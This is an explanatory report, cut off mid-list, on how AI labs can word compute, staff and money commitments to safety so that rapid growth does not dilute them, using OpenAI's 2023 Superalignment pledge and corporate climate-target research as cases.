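# How AI Labs Can Word Commitments of Compute, Staff and Money to Safety So That Growth Does Not Dilute Them

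## What safety resource commitments are and how growth weakens them

A safety resource commitment is a public promise by an AI lab to give a stated amount or share of its compute (computing power), staff or money to safety work. The labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm. Safety work is, loosely, the research and engineering that makes AI models less likely to cause harm, and the looseness of this definition causes many problems.

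OpenAI made the best-known promise in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on keeping superintelligent AI under control. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues urged labs to go further in 2024, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), the pseudonymous ptd proposed tying the commitment to AI capability instead of a date. Labs would owe safety a quarter of their compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on this index. ptd chose 25 percent by analogy with nuclear plants, which by ptd's estimate often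 put 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs into safety.

Labs also make promises about conduct, which growth does little to weaken. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported an agreement under which labs including OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Tripling in size the year after would not change whether a lab had hired an auditor by that date. A promise of resources, by contrast, specifies a quantity, and how much that quantity matters depends on how big the lab is when it delivers.

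### Compute, staff and money

Modern AI models run on specialised chips, and a lab's compute is the number of those chips it can use, weighted by how powerful they are. Analysts usually measure it in H100 equivalents, which is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, but their AI labs get only some of them.

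Gan describes three uses for all this compute. A lab serves customers by running finished models (inference) to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. It also does capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods, and safety research. All three uses draw on the same chips, so while a chip is used for safety, it can't be used to earn money or help build the next model. Research compute is the part of the total used to develop and study models, including for safety research, rather than to serve customers.

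The split of compute between research and customers changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI gave research the larger share in 2024 but divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Little stops a lab from shifting it again, since Anthropic, in a 2026 filing that Gan quotes, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" shared by customers, researchers, model builders and internal work. In the same filing, Anthropic says demand for compute has historically exceeded supply, so other teams want the chips that a safety team uses.

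It helps to see what a full breakdown might look like. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for slowing AI development by steering compute away from it, drew up a mock disclosure for an imaginary lab:

| Use of compute | Share of the whole |
|---|---|
| Research and development that advances capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output then feeds back into training | 2% |
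| Research and development with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Suppose the 4 percent of compute used for research with minimal effect on capabilities all goes to safety research. This lab could then accurately say that it gives safety 4 percent of its compute, or about 6 percent of its research compute. To interpret a promised percentage, readers need to know the total, meaning the quantity of which the lab has promised a share, and the counted safety work, meaning the activities the lab may count toward the commitment.

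Commitments of staff and money can also be unstable, although employees and dollars are easy to define. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, three and a half times the $489 million it spent a year earlier, as Dina reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). But $1.1 billion of that was stock-based pay. Personnel spending had fallen from $1.857 billion the quarter before, which the company attributed to some option awards becoming fully vested. A lab that had promised safety a share of personnel spending would have owed less that quarter for a reason unrelated to how many people work on safety.

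Compute spending has a similar problem. Short-term contracts made up $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill that quarter, and the company says they cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. A safety budget set in dollars therefore buys significantly less compute if the safety team's capacity comes from short-term contracts.

### How fast the labs grow

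In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI *Data Insights*, 18 November 2026), Josh You estimates that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is close to $40 billion a year, about ninety times the 2023 figure.

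If a lab pledges a fixed amount of compute to safety and its total compute quadruples within a year, the pledge's share of the total falls by three quarters. Few other industries have to write commitments that account for growth this fast. A charity's fixed annual pledge, for example, loses only a few percent of its value to inflation each year.

How fast growth dilutes a fixed commitment also depends on the commitment's unit. By OpenAI's own figures, the electrical power of the data centers it uses roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI puts that growth, measured in H100 equivalents, at about fourfold a year, or seventeenfold over the two years. A safety team guaranteed a fixed number of megawatts would have fallen behind the lab's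 growth, but by less than a team guaranteed a fixed number of 2023 chips. Revenue has risen about as steeply. OpenAI's annualized revenue went from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in one quarter, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

This pace may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two labs with a fifth of the world's supply quadruple their compute each year while the supply triples, they will hold about 80 percent of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centers, and spending on those is already approaching a trillion dollars a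 year. But even a slowdown would mean growth of something like 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI infers from OpenAI's own forecast for 2027. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute still loses more than half its share of the lab's total each year.

One could argue that a smaller share for safety isn't worse, because a thousand chips run as many experiments after the lab has grown as they did before, and a fixed sum of money buys more computing each year as chips improve. If safety research were a list of problems that took a known amount of resources to solve, a fixed amount would be enough, and the size of the rest of the lab wouldn't matter.

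The argument for committing a share of compute is that safety problems grow with the models. In Gan's model of a lab dividing its compute, danger rises with capability, because stronger models are likelier to end up with unintended goals and are harder to keep under control. How much the lab learns about safety depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, whatever the amount. These are assumptions, and nobody has measured the relationship, but they are plausible. Testing a large model costs more than testing a small one, and a safety team that has the resources to study only last year's models is studying the wrong ones. The share also reflects a lab's priorities in a way the amount can't, because it depends on how the lab chose to use the chips it gained.

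### Routes of dilution

Dilution is the loss of a commitment's real weight while the lab still formally meets the wording, or leaves it standing. It can happen in several ways:

- A fixed amount shrinks beside the lab. A promise of 43 million dollars a year would have equalled a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending in 2023 and would equal about a tenth of one percent of it now.
- The lab redefines the total. Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent, so 20 percent of the narrower total is only 16 percent of the wider one.
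- The lab counts more activities as safety. If the imaginary lab in Dean and Larsen's disclosure starts to count its misuse classifiers, its safety figure doubles from 4 to 8 percent and no chip changes jobs.
- The deadline is vague. A lab that promises a sum over several years, with no yearly instalments, can put off nearly all of it and be in breach on no particular day.
- The lab quietly changes the text. A promise on a company's own website lasts as long as the company leaves the page alone.
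- Nobody outside can check. If the lab publishes neither the total nor the counted safety work, a kept promise and a broken one look the same from outside.

Growth can weaken a commitment without anyone deciding to weaken it. The people who made the promise may all still be at the lab and still be sincere, yet the commitment shrinks relative to the lab as the lab grows. Redefining a total or editing the page that states the commitment requires someone to choose to do it, often for a respectable reason. For example, a lab could count misuse classifiers as safety work because they do make models safer, and OpenAI could exclude chips that Microsoft controls from its compute total because they arguably aren't OpenAI's.

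Closing one route to dilution also puts more pressure on the others. Once a lab promises a percentage, growth alone no longer erodes the promise, but the lab can still give safety fewer chips by narrowing the definition of the total. If the commitment defines the total tightly, the pressure moves to what counts as safety, which is harder to define because plenty of research advances both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen want each lab to sort its own workloads into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and an outside auditor to verify the result, but they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

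Outsiders can check almost nothing at present, which makes all the other routes easier to take. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute, and its summary begins, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Outsiders struggle to estimate even a lab's total compute. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else. When Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's 2025 spending, it could not separate staff costs from other expenses. If specialists can't estimate the total to within a factor of two, they can't check whether safety got its promised fraction.

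### Why climate pledges are a useful comparison

AI labs have made few safety resource commitments, while companies have been promising to limit their greenhouse gas emissions for much longer and in much larger numbers. In both cases, the companies are growing, choose their own baselines and report their own figures. An airline or retailer can make its progress look better by changing which emissions it counts or by starting from a year when they were unusually high. Critics and standard setters have had years to study these tactics and write rules against them.

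Four terms from corporate emissions reporting are useful for AI. A base year is the year against which a company compares its later figures. An absolute target limits a company's total emissions, whatever size the company becomes. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output or revenue, so a company can meet a target of halving its emissions per dollar and still double its total emissions if its revenue quadruples. Assurance is an outside auditor's opinion on the reported figures. Limited assurance means the auditor found no sign that the figures are wrong, and reasonable assurance means the auditor tested enough to say that they are right.

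The main difference between the two kinds of pledge is that climate pledges are meant to keep emissions down, while safety resource commitments are meant to keep resources up. This reverses which wording is strict. An absolute limit on emissions gets harder to meet as a company grows, because each new factory adds emissions. A fixed quantity of resources for safety gets easier to provide as a lab adds data centers. A target that scales with the company lets a growing polluter emit more, but it requires a growing lab to increase its safety resources in proportion.

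A company with a climate pledge benefits from leaving out emissions, so its auditor looks for omissions. A lab that has pledged a share of its compute to safety benefits from counting doubtful projects as safety work and from leaving chips out of its total, so its auditor has to check whether the safety figure is too high and whether the total is too low.

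## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, a blog post of 5 July 2023 about a new research team, and named no auditor for it. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to work out how to get AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent, a problem known as superintelligence alignment. They planned to build an AI system about as good at this research as a human expert, and then run it at very large scale.

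The plan depended more on compute than on staff. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said that the team had about 20 people and was unlikely to pass a hundred within the four years. He expected to add "millions of virtual people" instead, which would need compute to run. He said OpenAI chose 20 percent because it was large enough to look serious but left enough compute to train state-of-the-art models. He thought the pledge was plausibly worth more than all other investment in alignment combined.

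### What the wording allowed

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in the same post. In the summary at the top, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence.

"Secured to date" tied the total to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Leike told Filan, and Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that summer, that this meant all the compute OpenAI had access to or had ordered. OpenAI gave no figure for either part. The total could have come close to all the compute OpenAI then expected to have by 2027 if the orders ran several years ahead, but it was far smaller if they covered only a few months.

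The phrase also made the pledge a fixed amount, and Leike was open about this. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep giving 20 percent as its compute grew, Leike said "it depends how things go". Wiblin passed on a listener's worry that 20 percent of 2023's compute would be small compared with what OpenAI had later. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with earlier investment in alignment, which it would increase by much more than a factor of three. He was confident that the team could get more compute if it had a good plan for using it.

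People who repeated the pledge left out much of this. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes a tweet by Leike himself that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post described the total as the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if chips bought in 2026 would count. Wiblin, introducing his interview, spoke of "over 20% of their computational resources". A reader of any of these versions would have taken the pledge for a share commitment, which is a much bigger promise from a company growing this fast.

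"Dedicating" is vague too. A lab can dedicate chips by setting them aside so nobody else can use them, by writing them into a budget, or by agreeing to supply them when researchers ask. Leike seems to have meant something like the last. He told Filan that the team might need much less than the full amount, and that the commitment was a signal that "there will be compute to do this". On that reading, OpenAI could keep its promise even if the team used very little, as long as OpenAI didn't refuse reasonable requests within the 20 percent.

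OpenAI pledged the compute to "this effort" in the same sentence that announced the team, so most readers assumed that the compute was the team's. But later in the post, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team, better at running methods at scale, might use a lot of it.

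The 2023 text gives much less support to the idea that any safety work counts. OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to what it was already doing to make current models such as ChatGPT safe. Leike told Filan that aligning current models had become a project of probably more than a hundred people, or even hundreds. If all the compute used for that project counted toward the pledge, OpenAI could have gone some way toward 20 percent without giving superintelligence alignment any extra compute.

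OpenAI set no schedule for providing the compute over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous...* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

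The gap between these is large. Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 can do 100 units of work in a year and, for simplicity, that all of it was already running. The last column shows what OpenAI would have owed by mid-May 2024, when it shut the team down:

| Schedule | Each of years 1 to 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Owed by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | about 17 |
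| 5 percent every year | 5 | 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| 1 or 2 percent, then the rest | 1 to 2 | 14 to 17 | 20 | 1 to 2 |

The pledge probably most naturally means 20 percent every year, since a lab that dedicates a fifth of its chips for four years gives up a fifth of them in each year. But people also say "over the next four years" about a sum they mean to have spent by the end. Leaving most of the compute to the fourth year would be by far the easiest schedule for a growing lab, and would make the pledge impossible to breach early. The four years run until July 2027, so on that schedule most of the compute still isn't due.

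### What the team received

According to the half-dozen unnamed people who spoke to Kahn, OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter but never gave the team close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips, which the company called "flex" compute, but leadership routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

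These refusals are the most damaging part of the account. If "dedicating" compute only meant making chips available on request, low use would not show that OpenAI broke its pledge. But refusing requests from a team using far less than 20 percent is hard to reconcile with even that modest promise.

Five sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. But another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Either way, the pledge had little effect on the quarterly budget, where OpenAI decided who got chips.

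The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

Two former members have spoken under their own names. When Leike left, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", though in the posts that Kahn quotes he gives no figures and doesn't mention the 20 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had listed as a contributor to the 2023 announcement, told Dwarkesh Patel in a June 2024 interview that there was "a decision to not keep that commitment", and that OpenAI had used the commitment to recruit a lot of people. OpenAI had fired him by then, so he isn't a neutral witness. He also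 introduced the point by referring to press reports, which makes it hard to know how much he had seen himself.

The only published number for the actual share came two years later. In April 2026 Tech Brew reported that an investigation by The New Yorker put it at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Tech Brew doesn't give the investigation's source for the figure, include any response to it from OpenAI, or say what total the percentage is based on. That total could be the compute OpenAI was running in early 2024 or everything it had secured by July 2023, including orders, which are different amounts.

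If the figure does refer to the July 2023 total, it is far below what either of the even schedules required. But the team could have received the same amount in its first year if OpenAI was leaving most of the compute until the fourth, and the team had no way to rule out that interpretation of the pledge. Even the worst published figure is therefore consistent with OpenAI being on schedule. The old hardware doesn't show that OpenAI broke the pledge either, because OpenAI never promised a particular kind of chip.

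### What OpenAI told the Senate

Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman in a US Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment and, if so, what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered at the end of July that the company was upholding the commitment, as NDTV (2024) reported. Having said yes, he didn't have to give a number. Kwon described a promise of "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", and wrote that OpenAI had always meant it for safety work across the company and not for one team. Altman posted much the same thing on 1 August. By this point there were several versions of the pledge in circulation:

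| Version | Percentage of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | "This effort" | None given |
| OpenAI's fuller text, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| The senators, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | None given |
| Kwon, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
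| Altman, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

Kwon had a case on the narrow point that the compute was not meant for the Superalignment team, though some critics accused OpenAI of rewriting history when it said so. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and Leike told Wiblin the same thing within weeks, well before the dispute began.

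The rest of Kwon's version is harder to defend. He replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, a much larger category that includes the work on current models that OpenAI had described as separate. He also replaced four years with "multi-year", which removed the pledge's only deadline. Altman's version is even looser, because "the computing resources" could mean those OpenAI had in 2023 or those it has today. According to Tech Brew, he told The New Yorker in 2026 that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If safety-adjacent projects also count towards a lab's safety figure, it is hard to see what work the figure would exclude.

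OpenAI's defence does expose a gap in the case against it, because Kahn's sources described what only one team received. Even if they were right about everything, other teams could have been spending compute on the same problem, though there is little sign that they were. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out an approach that put much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. Testing is safety work, but OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of making those future models safe.

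### How strong the evidence is

The pledge, Leike's explanations of it, his complaint about compute, Aschenbrenner's accusation, the senators' questions and OpenAI's replies are on the record. Anonymous sources provided nearly all the information about quantities, including the distance from 20 percent, the refused requests and the lack of instructions on how to calculate the share. The basis for the 1 to 2 percent figure isn't public.

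Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity. OpenAI's separation agreements at the time allowed it to claw back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

Six people agreed on the main point, Leike complained openly about compute, and OpenAI answered a direct question from senators without giving a figure of its own. The team therefore probably got far less than a fifth of the July 2023 compute while it existed. It is much less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, but the company would have nearly as much trouble proving that it kept it. If it announced that it had spent the full 20 percent, critics could dispute the total, the kind of work and the dates, and the pledge's wording would not show who was right.

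### The clauses that were missing

The pledge would have needed the following to be testable:

- The size of the total on 5 July 2023, in chip-hours or another fixed unit, with a rule for chips on order. Without this, nobody can convert 20 percent into a quantity.
- A minimum for each year or quarter. The team was gone within eleven months, and at that point OpenAI could still say that it had more than three years left.
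- A description of the work that counts, including whether it covers safety work that OpenAI was already doing in July 2023.
- A rule for requests. If OpenAI had promised to grant any request for qualifying work until the 20 percent ran out, each refusal would have been a breach that the team could point to.
- A standard for the hardware, so that old chips count for less than new ones.
- A plan for the unspent compute if the team closes. OpenAI reassigned the researchers, but the pledge did not specify who would inherit their claim to the chips.
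- A regular report of the compute delivered, in the same unit as the total, with someone outside the company entitled to check it.

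## What happened to corporate climate pledges, and which designs held

OpenAI's pledge is a single case, and too little about it is public to show what better wording would have achieved. Companies have set thousands of climate targets, and some of those targets have reached their end dates. Researchers can compare the targets that companies met with those they missed or dropped, and look for differences in design.

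Most of this research uses answers to a yearly questionnaire about emissions and targets that CDP, a nonprofit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends to companies. CDP doesn't systematically verify the answers, so most of the results below depend on what companies report about themselves. Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 emissions come from their own sites and vehicles, scope 2 from producing the energy they buy, and scope 3 from the rest of their value chain, such as suppliers' factories.

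### How the targets for 2020 ended

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu traced targets that ended in 2020 at 1,041 companies. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. By their count, 633 companies (61 percent) achieved their targets and 88 (just under 9 percent) failed. The other 320 (31 percent) kept answering CDP's questionnaire but stopped mentioning the target before giving a result.

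Some of those 320 companies may have had a good reason, such as replacing the target with a more ambitious one. To see how many would have failed, Jiang and colleagues compared each absolute target with the emissions the company reported for 2020. About 63 percent would have missed. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the check covered only 117 companies. If the others would have missed at the same rate, around 200 companies dropped a target they would have missed, more than twice as many as reported a failure. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020.

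In 2020, for example, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its climate target for that year, Columbia News Service reported. By then the airline had two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

The true number of dropped targets is probably higher. Jiang and colleagues left out companies that stopped responding to CDP altogether, and they counted a company as a success if it met one 2020 target while quietly dropping another.

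The failures received little attention. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in plain words. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. The media covered three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had already admitted the miss in their reports.

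Companies also faced little penalty for missing a target. Compared with companies that succeeded, those that failed saw no significant change in share price, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing the targets had improved both ratings and media sentiment, so a company could benefit from a promise it later broke. FedEx and Kraft Heinz may be exceptions. Their shares fell by roughly 4 and 6 percent more than expected around the news coverage, and both received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but if the pattern is real, the penalty falls on companies that admit they missed their targets.

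Disclosure alone may not keep AI labs honest. In countries that require companies to disclose environmental data, 34 percent of companies dropped their targets, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it, or that reported successes are less reliable where disclosure is not required. A duty to publish emissions is different from a duty to report whether a target was kept, missed or dropped. Similarly, a lab could publish its compute figures every year and never again mention the share it had pledged to safety.

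### Absolute and intensity targets

Bolay, Bjørn and colleagues (2024), in *What drives companies' progress on their emission reduction targets?*, tested 120 features of companies and their targets to see which ones went with progress. They started with 4,341 targets for scope 1 and 2 emissions from CDP's 2020 questionnaire. After removing those with missing or inconsistent data, they had 1,528 targets at 1,030 companies. They gave each target a score:

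P = E − T + 1

E is the fraction of the promised cut that the company has made so far, and T is the fraction of the time that has passed, with both kept between 0 and 1. A company that has made 60 percent of its cut in 30 percent of the time scores 1.3. A score of 1 means the company is on a straight line from base year to deadline, and a lower score means it is behind.

Companies had met or were on track for 55 percent of the targets. For another 15 percent they had cut emissions too slowly, and for the remaining 30 percent their emissions had risen since the base year. *Behind Schedule* (Aldy, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 72 percent of companies were behind, but it used a smaller sample of large American companies, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

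Bolay and colleagues found that companies, on average, made more progress on absolute targets than on intensity targets. The type of target was one of only five features that mattered in all six of their statistical models. They also cite earlier research on 1,335 companies, which linked absolute targets to falling emissions.

Bolay and colleagues compared unlike targets by converting them all into absolute ones. A company that grew faster than it expected could have met its intensity target and still look behind after the conversion. The result therefore shows that total emissions stayed closer to plan under absolute targets, but not that companies keep absolute promises more often. For understanding dilution, the finding about total emissions is more useful.

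As an AI lab grows, a promise to give safety a share of its resources becomes harder to keep than a promise of a fixed amount. The climate evidence therefore favours promising a share, though only by analogy.

In Bolay and colleagues' sample, companies made less progress on ambitious targets than on modest ones. The typical target was a cut of 2 percent a year, but the typical target already achieved was a cut of only 1.4 percent. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between ambition and failure in the targets for 2020. If the first result is right, a drafter who copies the pledges with the best completion record will copy some that required very little.

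### Flattering base years and moving deadlines

In Bolay and colleagues' sample, companies had already met 19 percent of the targets in the year they set them. On average, they had made about a third of the promised cut by then. Some had made real reductions early. Others may have picked a base year with unusually high emissions, so that a return to normal looked like progress, and some aimed low. The targets that were already met when set typically required cuts of 1 percent a year. Some companies that announced a target in 2015 or later measured it from as far back as 1990.

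The base-year figures were also unreliable. Bolay and colleagues excluded 1,206 of the 2,734 targets with complete data, mainly because the base-year emissions given for the target didn't match those the company reported elsewhere in its answers. They allowed a difference of only 1 percent, which is strict, but both figures were supposed to describe the same emissions in the same year.

An AI lab could get the same head start by pledging the share of compute it already gives to safety. Outsiders can't tell whether the pledge requires any change unless the lab also publishes its current share.

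Companies also change roughly half of active targets before the target year, according to *Evolving Practices of Corporate Carbon Target Management* (Callery and Kim, 2023). Emissions tended to be higher after a change, especially one that lowered the cut required each year.

Some revised climate targets look more ambitious but require less effort each year. Suppose a company replaces a promise to cut emissions by 20 percent over ten years with a promise to cut them by 30 percent over twenty. The headline number rises by half, but the average annual cut falls by a quarter, from 2 percentage points to 1.5. Callery and Kim (2025), in *Set & Done?*, call this a deceptive target change and found many cases in ten years of CDP data. They summarise the results in *Do companies use long-term carbon targets to defer near-term action on emissions?*, on the Journal of Management Studies' website. Companies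 that made such changes went on to increase their near-term emissions significantly more than others.

Media scrutiny of a company's climate record made these changes less likely, but shareholder climate resolutions and long-term institutional ownership made them more likely. Callery and Kim attribute the shareholder effect to investors pushing for a bigger headline number, which companies give them while protecting themselves against missing it. An AI lab under pressure to raise its safety percentage could similarly announce a higher figure with a later date.

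Bolay and colleagues also found that companies made more progress on targets with longer time frames. This is consistent with the result above, because a target that was long-term from the start differs from one whose deadline has moved. However, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) point out that long-term net-zero targets are highly visible but hard to verify in the near term, so some companies may adopt them to satisfy outsiders without changing much. Long-term pledges therefore need to include something that outsiders can check within the first year or two.

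### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft are the closest parallels to AI labs, because AI is driving their growth too. Both made large climate pledges at the start of the decade and then built data centers much faster than they had planned.

Microsoft promised in 2020 to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon from the air than it emits. In its 2025 fiscal year it emitted about 20.3 million metric tons, up from 16.2 million a year earlier and nearly 58 percent above its 2020 baseline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions* (2026). The pledge still stands, and Microsoft wrote in its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* that it was not lowering its ambition. It estimated that emissions would have reached 34 million tons without four of its measures, including buying carbon-free electricity.

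Google aims to halve its emissions across all three scopes from their 2019 level by 2030. ESG Dive reported that they are now 81 percent above that level, so Google would have to cut them by about 72 percent in five years to reach its goal. They rose 18 percent in 2025, the largest yearly increase Google has reported, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, puts the rise at 16 percent. Google says its climate goals are "getting harder".

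How well these companies appear to be doing depends heavily on which emissions they count. Google's operational emissions (scopes 1 and 2) fell by 2 percent in 2025 even though its electricity use rose by 37 percent, because it had bought a great deal of clean energy, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"* (2026). The increase in its emissions came from scope 3, largely from the manufacture of chips and servers. If Google had pledged to cut only its operational emissions, 2025 would have counted as progress.

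A company can meet a target for emissions per dollar of revenue while its total emissions rise. In *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report*, Microsoft described a 23.4 percent rise in its emissions since 2020 as modest beside revenue growth of 71 percent. Its emissions per dollar of revenue had fallen by about 28 percent, so it would have met a target of cutting them by 25 percent.

Part of Microsoft's latest increase comes from stricter accounting. It stopped using one type of renewable energy certificate, which had lowered its reported emissions without necessarily adding clean power to the grid. Partly for this reason, scope 2 rose from nearly 2 percent of its total emissions to 13 percent. Microsoft deserves some credit for choosing a method that made it look worse. But the old certificates had made its earlier figures look better than they should have, much as counting work of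 doubtful value would inflate a lab's safety figure.

Neither company has been typical. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Emission Impossible* (2026) reports that median scope 1 emissions in the Russell 3000, an index of US listed companies, fell by 41 percent between 2021 and 2025. Some of that drop is probably due to changes in how companies collect and calculate their data. The median for the larger companies of the S&P 500 was about the same in both years. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) also found that open retreats from net-zero targets were still the exception in 2025.

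The absolute pledges did not keep emissions down at Google or Microsoft, but the shortfall was obvious years before the deadline because both companies had named a base year and kept publishing totals. OpenAI gave no figures for its compute pledge, so more than three years later nobody outside the company can tell how much of it has been met.

### What outside approval adds

A company can ask the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a standard-setting body, to check its target. The SBTi approves targets that are consistent with what is needed according to climate science. It looks mainly at whether the promise is big enough.

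The evidence that SBTi approval helps is weak. Companies with approval made better progress than others with ambitious targets in Bolay and colleagues' main model, but not in their other five. Bjørn, Tilsted and colleagues (2022), in *Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned?*, reviewed two earlier counts of approved targets. In one, 81 companies were behind on 35 percent of their targets, and in the other, 297 companies were behind on 42 percent. Bolay and colleagues found that companies were behind on 45 percent of targets of all kinds. Approved targets are usually more ambitious, so a similar record may still mean larger emissions cuts.

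Bolay and colleagues also found no sign that third-party verification was associated with better progress. This isn't very surprising, because an auditor can confirm that a company reported its emissions correctly even if they rose.

In 2024 the SBTi removed companies that had promised to submit a target and missed the deadline. It didn't need the companies to admit the failure, because a missing submission is easy to spot. But this penalty did not apply to companies that submitted a target and then failed to meet it.

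#### Version 2.0 of the net-zero standard

In June 2026 the SBTi published version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, which companies can use from February 2027 to set targets. The *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Main Changes Document* (2026) states that one purpose of the new version was to build in an assessment of whether companies achieve their targets.

The new rules are tighter in several places:

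- Companies must complete an assessment within 12 months of a target's end, covering progress, obstacles and planned action, as Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* explains. Under this rule a target can't just fade away, as 320 companies' targets for 2020 did.
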